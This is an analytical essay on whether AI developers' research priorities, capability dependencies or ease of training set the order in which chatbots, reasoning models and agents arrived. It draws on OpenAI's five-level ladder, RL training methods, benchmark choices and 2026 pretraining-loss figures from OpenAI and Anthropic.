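# Did AI developers' research priorities set the order in which AI capabilities arrived?

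## What order did AI capabilities arrive in, and what are the rival explanations?

A capability ladder lists levels of AI capability in a fixed order. In July 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, presented its staff with a ladder of five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Systems matching the first four levels have since appeared in roughly that order. Each ability may need the one before it, in which case no developer could have built them in a different order. Or developers may have set the order by deciding what to fund and train first. The answer matters to anyone who uses a ladder to predict what comes next, because an order set by developers' choices can change if they choose differently.

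### OpenAI's five levels

The ladder became public through Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, which came out on 11 July 2024, a day before Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, described the same scheme. In Bloomberg's account the levels are roughly these:

1. Chatbots: AI that can converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners: systems that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools to hand.
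3. Agents: systems that can act for a user over several days.
4. Innovators: AI that can come up with new innovations.
5. Organisations: AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

Whether AI has reached a rung depends on how the rung is worded. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives shorter definitions, from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced, which define an agent as a system that can take actions. A program that clumsily fills in one web form meets that definition but falls far short of working for days. The fourth rung is also loose, since AI that "can aid in invention" is a much lower bar than AI that invents.

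A reader can take a ladder as a classification, which sorts the systems that exist, or as a forecast, which predicts that systems on one rung will come before systems on the next. Bloomberg described OpenAI's levels as a classification system for tracking progress, and compared a similar five-level framework from Google DeepMind, published in November 2023, to the scales that the car industry uses for self-driving. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI* turned the same five levels into steps on the way to superintelligence. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.)

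DeepMind's tiers, which include "expert" and "superhuman", grade how well a system performs. A system that beats every human expert has by definition passed the expert tier, so the order of those tiers could hardly be wrong. OpenAI's levels are different kinds of ability, and the definition of "agent" doesn't require reasoners to come first. If reasoners did come first, that order is a fact about how people build AI and needs an explanation.

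### How developers build a model

The systems in question are large language models. A developer makes one in two broad stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The result is a base model. Developers measure its quality by pretraining loss, which is how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in position i, then

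L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Lower loss is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and at one quarter the loss is 1.39. Some developers call this loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it is 2 and 4 in these two cases, as if the model were guessing among two or four equally likely tokens.

A base model can continue a document, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully. It gains that tendency in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. OpenAI (2022) explained that, for ChatGPT, human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model that scores answers, and adjusted the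 chatbot towards answers with high scores. This last step is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scorer was the weak point because a plausible wrong answer could score well. OpenAI listed among ChatGPT's limitations that its reinforcement learning had "no source of truth".

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judgement with a program that checks the answer. Take a maths problem with a known solution. The model writes, say, eight attempts, and the program gives 1 to each correct final answer and 0 to each wrong one. In GRPO, the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, training then compares every attempt with the average of its group:

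advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training shifts the model towards what it did in the correct attempts. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

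This kind of training produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced one, o1, and reported that reinforcement learning had improved its ability to correct errors, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when stuck. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, and *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) reports that essentially every major developer followed with one.

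An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The agent described in OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) receives a screenshot of a web page, clicks or types something, and receives the next screenshot. It repeats this loop until it finishes the task or hands control back to the user. A coding agent runs a similar loop with files, commands and test results.

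### The sequence since 2022

A capability arrives on the date it passes a stated threshold, such as a first demonstration, a usable product or reliable performance. These dates can be far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in widely used products. The dates below are when a product, preview or mathematical result was publicly released.

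- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, on the date given by HISTORY.com Editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*.
- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, an early version of o1.
- 22 October 2024: Anthropic, a rival developer, opens a public test of "computer use", in which its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet operates a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) presents it as the first such offering from a frontier model.
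- 23 January 2025: OpenAI releases Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States.
- 24 February 2025: Anthropic previews Claude Code, which Willison (2025) describes as a command-line tool that can read and modify files and run commands, so that it can write code and test it.
- 17 July 2025: OpenAI brings browsing and research together in ChatGPT agent, which works on its own computer, as OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced.
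- September 2026: OpenAI releases a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.
- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, which he found working with Claude.

Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports both mathematical results. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, rather than an ordinary paper. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after the release.

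### Three explanations

One explanation is dependency, meaning that developers cannot build the later capability without the earlier one, or can do so only at much greater cost. This is hard to dispute for pretraining, which Raschka calls the required foundation for everything else. The reward calculation above shows one reason, since a model that never solves a problem gives reinforcement learning nothing to reward. The costs also fit this explanation, because adding reasoning was cheap for a developer that had already paid for the base model. Raschka cites an estimate of $294,000 for training R1 on top of DeepSeek's existing model V3, and about $5 million for V3 itself, leaving out salaries and experiments.

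For more advanced capabilities, the argument that they depend on earlier ones rests on how errors accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, it will finish a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply to a model that can notice and repair its mistakes. OpenAI credited reasoning with giving Operator that ability. Operator's underlying model combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning.

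A strict version of the dependency explanation has a problem, though. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer, but it was not a reasoning model. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four months later. The October model was a poor agent in absolute terms, scoring 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, when it worked from screenshots alone. But the next-best system scored 7.8%, and Anthropic reported that its model scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, which was higher than o1-preview's score. So developers could build a basic agent without a reasoning model, though they may have needed one to build a good agent.

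A developer's research priorities are how it divides its computing power, staff and data spending among its goals. The priorities explanation holds that capabilities arrived in the order in which developers put resources into them. Companies have been fairly open about shifting their priorities. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* says the company optimised "somewhat less" for maths and programming competitions and more for the tasks that businesses bring to its models. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* reported that agents had rapidly become a top priority at the big labs. There is also direct evidence that training a model on a particular skill improves that skill. When OpenAI trained o1 further on programming, the resulting model rose from the 89th to the 93rd percentile of human competitors in simulated contests.

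This evidence doesn't settle much yet. Launch posts are partly advertising, and a company can announce a change of focus without disclosing how much computing power it moved. A few percentile points in programming contests also don't show that priorities can determine which of two rungs comes first. The priorities explanation does, however, fit the way the ladder was written. OpenAI's executives and other senior leaders wrote it, and they also have a large say in what the company builds. At the meeting where they presented it, they told staff that the company was on the cusp of the second rung and demonstrated a research project that, in OpenAI's view, showed new skills approaching human-like reasoning. Because the company was already working on the second rung, listing it next was not much of a prediction, and the later rungs may have been partly a work plan.

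Another explanation is tractability, or how much progress a unit of effort produces in a domain, given its data, feedback and existing methods. Maths and code can be checked automatically at little cost, whereas judging an essay or a business decision takes a person, which is slow and expensive. In late 2025, Raschka found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was still applied mainly to maths and code. The gains were uneven in the way tractability would suggest. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some natural-language tasks. The 2026 results also fit this explanation. The Riemann proof is an extreme case of work that a machine can check, because no person could sensibly read its 17 million lines, and the checking programs processed them in about a day.

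The ease explanation is the hardest to separate from the priorities explanation, because companies looking for quick returns will spend the most where progress takes the least effort. Heavy spending will then be followed by early success, just as it would be if spending alone had caused the success.

The effect of developers' priorities is hard to separate from the effect of how easy each capability was to build, because developers can shift money toward work that is going well. Suppose two capabilities need the same total progress, and effort on the first produces progress twice as fast. A developer that splits its budget evenly gets the first in 12 months and the second in 24. If it instead puts three quarters of the budget into the first because that work is going well, the first arrives in 8 months and the second in 48. The second now takes six times as long as the first, where ease alone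 would have made it twice as long. The spending decision widened the gap, but it was itself a response to ease, and the easier capability came first under both budgets. To reverse the order, the developer would have had to put more than two thirds of its money into the harder capability and keep it there while seeing faster progress on the easier one. Real research is far less linear, but a more realistic model would still mix the two causes. Separating them requires cases where developers put most of their money into the harder capability.

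## What would show that priorities caused the order?

To say that priorities caused the order is to say that the capabilities would have arrived in a different order if developers had divided their effort differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the best-known account of causes in these terms, which the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973. On that account, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow for chance, so that the effect need only have been much less likely without the cause. The looser version suits research, where luck matters. The claim to test is then that the sequence of chatbots, reasoners and agents would have been much less likely under a different division of effort.

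Priorities could have affected when every capability arrived without causing the order. If extra money made agents arrive a year earlier but still after reasoners, the spending would explain the date agents arrived but not why reasoners came first.

The claim is also about developers as a group, so the test is whether a different division of effort across the whole industry would have changed the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an assassin who shoots a dictator while a second assassin, ready to fire, sees the shot and holds back. The first assassin's shot kills the dictator, but he would have died without it. Reasoning models may be a similar case. If OpenAI had not released o1, another developer might have released a reasoning model soon afterwards, and reasoning models would still have come before agents. One company's choice can therefore cause a capability to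 arrive even though the order doesn't depend on that choice.

### Full dependency, partial dependency and independence

One capability can depend on another fully or partially. If the dependency is full, no budget can reverse the order, but if it is partial, the later capability can be developed without the earlier one and just costs more. If two capabilities are independent, work on one neither helps nor hinders the other.

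Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) made this idea measurable in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. They count skill A as a prerequisite of skill B if a model trained on both needs no more data to learn B than a model trained on B alone. By that standard, a prerequisite need not be logically necessary. In one experiment, a model learned to give the ones digit of a sum in 32% fewer steps when it also trained on the tens digit, which isn't needed to work out the ones digit.

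Suppose, using invented numbers, that reasoning takes 6 units of effort and agency (the ability to act as an agent) takes 9, and that the two are independent. The industry puts in 1 unit a month, divided between them in a fixed split. With an even split, reasoning arrives after 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months and agency after 9 ÷ 0.5 = 18. With a quarter of the effort on reasoning and three quarters on agency, reasoning takes 24 months and agency 12. Agency arrives first whenever its share is above 60%.

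Now suppose that effort on agency is only a third as productive until reasoning arrives, perhaps because early agents can't notice their own mistakes. With a quarter of effort on reasoning and three quarters on agency, agency has 24 × 0.75 ÷ 3 = 6 of its 9 units when reasoning arrives in month 24. The remaining 3 units take 4 months at the full rate, so agency arrives in month 28, after reasoning. Putting 10% on reasoning and 90% on agency still reverses the order, because agency advances by 0.3 units a month and arrives in month 30, while reasoning takes until month 60.

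Each cell below gives the month in which reasoning arrives, followed by the month for agency. All the numbers are invented.

| Reasoning / agency share | Independent | Partial dependency | Full dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 12, 18 | 12, 26 | 12, 30 |
| 25 / 75 | 24, 12 | 24, 28 | 24, 36 |
| 10 / 90 | 60, 10 | 60, 30 | 60, 70 |

Under partial dependency, priorities can still reverse the order, but only if agency gets more than about 82% of the budget. Compared with an even split, a 10/90 split delays reasoning by four years and agency by four months. A developer that cared only about agents would do better to build reasoning first. If it spent its whole budget on reasoning for six months and then on agency for nine, it would have agents in month 15, compared with month 27 if it never worked on reasoning.

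This makes the counterfactual harder to interpret. The industry in the example could have reversed the order, so in one sense its priorities caused the order. But almost any sensible developer would have chosen the same priorities because of the dependency between the capabilities. On Lewis's account, the alternatives that count are the ones that depart least from what actually happened, and a budget that makes everything arrive later would be a large departure.

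### Developers fund what already looks promising

Because developers shift money toward work that is going well, heavy funding before a breakthrough doesn't prove that the funding caused it. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, asked Sholto Douglas, who was working on scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic, why companies weren't spending more on it. By Patel's rough figures, they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a base model and only about $1 million on reinforcement learning. Douglas answered that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits a lot of computing power. He also said that OpenAI used ten times as much computing power for o3, the successor to o1, once o1 looked good.

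Medical researchers face the same problem. *Assessment and control for confounding by indication in observational studies* (1999) describes the bias that arises when doctors prescribe a drug for a condition that itself raises the risk of the outcome under study. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, it can look harmful even when it helps. In AI the bias is probably in the opposite direction, so funding looks more effective than it is.

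Medical researchers can partly address this problem, for example by comparing similar patients and adjusting for known differences. The 1999 paper also calculates that, to explain away a 57% higher risk among treated patients, a hidden factor present in 20% of patients would have to raise the odds of both the treatment and the outcome four- or fivefold. That is reassuring for many drug studies but less so here, because whether a program can check the answers to a task could plausibly have an effect that large on both funding and progress. There are also only a few capabilities and developers to compare, whereas a medical study may have thousands of patients.

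The right comparison changes only how much money coding gets and keeps coding exactly as easy as it was. If we instead reason that without funding, coding must have looked hard and so would have arrived late, we also change how easy it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such reasoning a backtracking counterfactual. Lewis excluded it because it makes two effects of a common cause look like cause and effect.

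### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Several kinds of evidence would help, though each has a weakness.

- Labs with different priorities are the closest thing to a natural experiment. If a lab that put agents first also got agents first, that would favour priorities. If labs with very different budgets all got the same order, dependency or ease would be more likely.
- Some domains may have received a lot of money and stayed slow, which would show that money isn't enough. Computer use is a possible case. Douglas told Patel that models were a little worse at it than expected, but called this temporary and gave no spending figures.
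- Other domains may have advanced without funding. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train this model on security tasks, and that its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. So a capability can arrive without a budget of its own, although here closely related training supplied it.
- Early attempts at agents that failed would suggest dependency, provided the attempts were serious. In the invented example, a developer that spends three quarters of its budget on agency under partial dependency has only 3 of the 9 units after a year. If it gave up then, it might wrongly conclude that agents were impossible without reasoning.
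- Controlled training experiments avoid the confounding, because researchers change what a model trains on and keep the rest the same. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that 27 of 40 small networks learned a combined task when their training included its component tasks, and none of 40 did without them. They call the task "fairly contrived", and it is a long way from a commercial agent.

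### The order depends on what people measure

The dates on a ladder come from tests and product launches, so the observed order partly reflects what people chose to test. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) lists 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models. After 2023 these companies adopted many more tests of maths and programming, along with tests of image understanding, general knowledge and skills such as tool use. The paper reports no new tests of commonsense reasoning or reading comprehension in that period, although it classes one 2025 test, of whether knowledge carries over between languages, as reading comprehension. The list has eight maths tests, seven programming tests and one commonsense test, which dates from 2019.

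Deveci and Ataman suggest that companies may test coding and tool use because customers pay for them. In that case the tests reflect priorities too, and a capability that companies cared less about could have improved without anyone recording it. Companies also tend to drop a benchmark once their models do well on it, so they may have stopped using the old commonsense and reading tests because models had already mastered them. That can't be the full explanation, because other researchers had published further tests in both areas and the three companies didn't use them.

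Counting solved benchmarks can also mislead, because a domain that keeps getting harder tests will look unsolved for longer. Deveci and Ataman treat a benchmark as solved once a model scores at least 80%. By that rule, models had solved 27 of the 52 benchmarks by 2025, including most of the maths, commonsense and reading tests but few of the programming ones. Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025. The attention that companies gave to programming may therefore have made it look as if it arrived later than commonsense.

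Companies have kept using coding tests since then. *SLR-Eval* (2026) counted 26 public coding benchmarks in 39 model releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026. In 24 of them, each task states what the program must do, and the grading checks whether it does. According to their public documentation, none has tasks in which the model must judge whether the required behaviour is sound. So even for programming, the record mostly covers the part that is easiest to check. It would be hard to tell from these tests when models became good at deciding what software should do.

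Missing scores also make it harder to follow one capability on one test over several years. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Several models had already passed 90% on MMLU, and developers often deliberately leave out scores on a test like that, so their absence isn't evidence of weakness.

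### The arrival threshold can swap two rungs

Even when people agree on a test, the order of arrival can depend on what score counts as arrival. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the success rate of agents starts at zero and rises by 2.5 percentage points a month, while that of reasoning stays at zero until month 6 and then rises by 5 points a month. With a threshold of 10%, agents arrive in month 4 and reasoning in month 8. With a threshold of 50%, reasoning arrives in month 16 and agents in month 20. The two success rates are equal at 30%, so any lower threshold puts agents first and any higher one puts reasoning first, without any change in what developers did.

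Similarly, Anthropic opened computer use to the public before it had a reasoning model. Agents came first if a first public demonstration is enough, but reasoning models came first if agents have to work for several days, as on OpenAI's ladder. In the 2025 interview, after the reasoning model came out, Douglas told Patel that reinforcement learning had reached expert human performance in maths and competitive programming, but that long-running agents were still to come.

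When a capability counts as having arrived also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Patel mentioned research from Tsinghua University in which base models, given enough tries, answered questions as well as reasoning models did. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent try has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96% chance of at least one right answer in 64 tries. The base model therefore already has the capability if one success in 64 tries is enough, but gains it only with further training if the first answer must be right. Douglas doubted that the result was good evidence about larger training runs, because the researchers had probably used far less computing power for reinforcement learning than had gone into the base models.

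Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, measured how much the threshold matters during pretraining. They tracked when small open models from four families learned 91 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running". They compared the models' learning orders using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. When a task counted as learned at a fixed accuracy, the average correlation was between 0.79 and 0.86, depending on the exact rule. When it counted as learned at a set fraction of each model's own best score, the average fell to about 0.5, and some pairs of models had correlations below 0.1.

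Liu and colleagues think this is because a weak model can reach half of its own best score early without being good at the task. A fixed threshold is therefore better for comparing developers, as long as the analyst sets it before looking at the dates.

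## Did labs turn to reinforcement learning because pretraining had stopped paying?

The usual account is that developers built reasoning models in response to disappointing results from pretraining. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by pretraining bigger ones on more text. In November 2024, press reports said that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller step up from GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3. The same month, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. By then, OpenAI and several rivals were already working hard on reinforcement learning.

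If that account is right, developers' priorities explain little, because every developer would have met the same problem at about the same time and looked for another method, whatever it had hoped to build. The record of finished models gives the account some support. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. A year without a better model is consistent with a slowdown, but rivals were also still catching up with OpenAI.

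Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's co-founders, explained the change differently in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025). He wrote that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards offered so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining". Earlier kinds of post-training were short and used little computing power, but a program that checks answers is much harder to game, so developers could train against it for far longer. Karpathy says this is why the models of 2025 were about the same size as their predecessors but had much longer reinforcement learning runs. Pretraining may still have been working when developers chose reinforcement learning as the better use of their money.

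It is also possible that some pretraining runs went badly for ordinary reasons, such as engineering faults, which developers could fix and later did.

These explanations have different implications for the order in which capabilities arrived. If the returns to pretraining had run out, even a developer with no interest in reasoning would have ended up working on it. If particular runs failed for fixable reasons, a luckier or more competent developer could have kept improving its base models and put off the turn to reinforcement learning by a year or two. If reinforcement learning was just cheaper, turning to it was a choice, although most developers would have made the same one.

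### Work on reasoning started before the slowdown

OpenAI was training models to reason long before anyone reported trouble with pretraining. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, from August 2025, traces o1 to a team called MathGen that was teaching models to solve problems from high-school maths competitions, which they were bad at. Hunter Lightman, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, was already on the team when his colleagues launched ChatGPT.

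Pretraining was going very well at the time. OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later, and the loss figures discussed below put it far ahead of GPT-3.5. So a plateau can't be why OpenAI began this work, although it could be a reason the company later spent so much on it. Although people inside OpenAI would have known about a disappointing run before journalists did, o1-preview came out in September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion, and the research behind it was older still.

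After advances in 2023, OpenAI set up a team called "Agents" to take the approach further. According to All Global News' *inside openai's quest to make ai do anything for you*, which retells TechCrunch's article, the researcher Daniel Selsam led the team, and OpenAI didn't at first separate reasoning models from agents as people now do. The company wanted systems that could handle complicated tasks. The team's work went into o1, which also needed a large share of OpenAI's skilled staff and processors.

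This is awkward for a simple version of the priorities explanation, because a team named after agents, the third rung of OpenAI's ladder, helped to build a reasoning model, the second. If the company was aiming at agents all along, something other than its aims put reasoning first. Perhaps agents needed reasoning, or perhaps reasoning was easier to train. The evidence is weak, since we can't infer much about a team's budget from its name, and the account comes from people looking back after o1 had succeeded. OpenAI also chose to approach agents through competition maths, where a program can check the answer, when it might have started with web browsing.

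The decision to spend heavily seems to have followed early results. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, one of the researchers behind o1 said that OpenAI goes after an idea when "the trends start to line up", and that this was when he became convinced. Ilge Akkaya, who was also interviewed, had first joined OpenAI's robotics team because she thought robotics was the way to general intelligence, and said she had been wrong about the path several times. OpenAI was therefore trying more than one route, and it gave reasoning more resources as that approach began to work. Sholto Douglas described the same caution at Anthropic.

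### What OpenAI's loss figures show

Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge pretraining by finished products, which also reflect everything done after pretraining. Then Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's base models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that the many other AI methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining creates, and that pretraining loss is therefore the measure to track.

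OpenAI measured each model's loss on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had barely lower loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had lower loss than either. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

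Loss then began to fall again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI had published figures for 13 models, and in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, has a loss of 0.761. That improvement would have taken six and a half years at the old rate, but takes 11 months at the new one.

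The numbers look small because they are averages per token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a difference of 0.143 in loss adds up to 14.3, so the newer model gives the passage a probability e^14.3, or about 1.6 million, times as high as the older one did.

The graph seems to contradict the usual account, because pretraining could hardly have made its fastest recorded progress in 2026 if its returns had run out in 2024. However, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured that progress. Mowshowitz doubts this, but concedes that it is possible and that the set of test code is small.

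A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could cause this. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for the change. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 910, but its loss per token is 1.01. By the same conversion, GPT-4o's reported loss of 0.904 per new token would be 0.81 per old token, a large improvement on GPT-4. The 10% reduction in tokens is invented, but an uncorrected change could make pretraining look as if it had stalled between 2023 and 2024 when it hadn't. It would not explain the sudden fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

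The choice of test matters too. A developer that puts more code into its pretraining data will probably get lower loss on code, even if its models are no better at predicting anything else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous details that may still bring labs gains. Raschka takes OpenAI's figures to confirm that pretraining had kept improving while most of the attention went elsewhere.

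### Anthropic's loss fell more steadily

Anthropic's figures are a useful check because the company measures loss on different data. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to OpenAI's proposal to base safety limits on it. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because their losses are in different units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

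The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 published the figures behind Anthropic's loss curve in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It reported a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The next two Sonnet models, up to February 2025, had nearly the same loss. Claude Mythos Preview had reached 0.250 by April 2026, and an unreleased internal model reached 0.225 in November 2026.

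机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The figures it lists support a milder description. Loss fell by about 0.027 a year before the flat stretch and by about 0.031 a year from its end to November 2026. Between April and November 2026 alone the rate was about 0.043 a year, which is around 1.6 times the early rate, and that calculation relies on the internal model. (Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's internal model out of their fit, so their sevenfold figure doesn't depend on it.)

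The loss of Anthropic's models stayed flat for at least eight months, then fell about as fast as before, perhaps somewhat faster. The loss of OpenAI's models fell very slowly for almost three years, then rapidly. If pretraining had stopped producing gains for everyone, the two curves should look more alike. This suggests that a good part of OpenAI's plateau was particular to OpenAI, or to how it measured loss. Even Anthropic's pause may not mean that it had failed to improve its pretraining. Three models with the same loss could easily have been built on one base, or on very similar ones, while the company concentrated on what comes after pretraining.

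### Models with the same loss and very different scores

Kaplan used both sets of figures to show how much pretraining loss fails to measure. Some models have almost the same loss but very different scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the figures as 机器之心 reports them. The model listed as Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced computer use.

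| Model | Pretraining loss (own company's scale) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss hardly changed. That is a large gain, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150) are 20 points apart on a comparable scale in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

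The comparison holds the quality of pretraining roughly constant, so whatever raised the scores must have come after pretraining. Among the Claude models, Claude 3.6 gained 2.9 points over Claude 3.5 in four months without being a reasoning model. Claude 3.7, the first Claude reasoning model, gained another 7.6 in the next four. Ordinary improvements in post-training therefore helped a bit, but most of the rise came when Anthropic added reasoning.

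GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. OpenAI's supposedly disappointing pretraining run had therefore produced a clearly better model, though it gained less than o1, which had come out first. Kaplan mentioned GPT-4.5 to argue that a safety limit based on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

These comparisons can't separate many of the effects involved. Some of the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 came from the longer reasoning that o1 writes out, and users pay for that extra computing power with every answer. Pretraining loss doesn't capture this benefit, because writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news's account of OpenAI's post.

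Two base models with equal loss on a small set of OpenAI's code may not be equally good at everything else. The index is made of benchmarks, which lean towards the maths and programming that reinforcement learning targets, so a different mixture of tests might have put GPT-4.5 closer to o3. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public gets them. That would distort a comparison between the companies, but not one between GPT-4o and o1.

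The table's most important omission for this question is cost. It shows that training after pretraining could raise a model's score by more than GPT-4.5's improved base did, but we cannot tell which was better value because neither company has published what each cost. The table also doesn't show whether the reinforcement learning depended on a strong base model or would have worked on a much weaker one.

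In 2026, changes in loss have still not matched changes in capability. An internal Anthropic model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, had a worse loss of 0.243 but a better score of 177.4. OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster since early 2026, but METR found that the capability index hasn't sped up nearly as much, according to 机器之心.

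### Which capabilities sped up

If reinforcement learning caused the gains, progress should have accelerated most in the areas that developers trained for. Epoch AI tested part of this in April 2026 by looking at four measures of capability:

- its own index
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time
- an index that Epoch built from several maths benchmarks
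- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write working code for unusual machine-learning problems.

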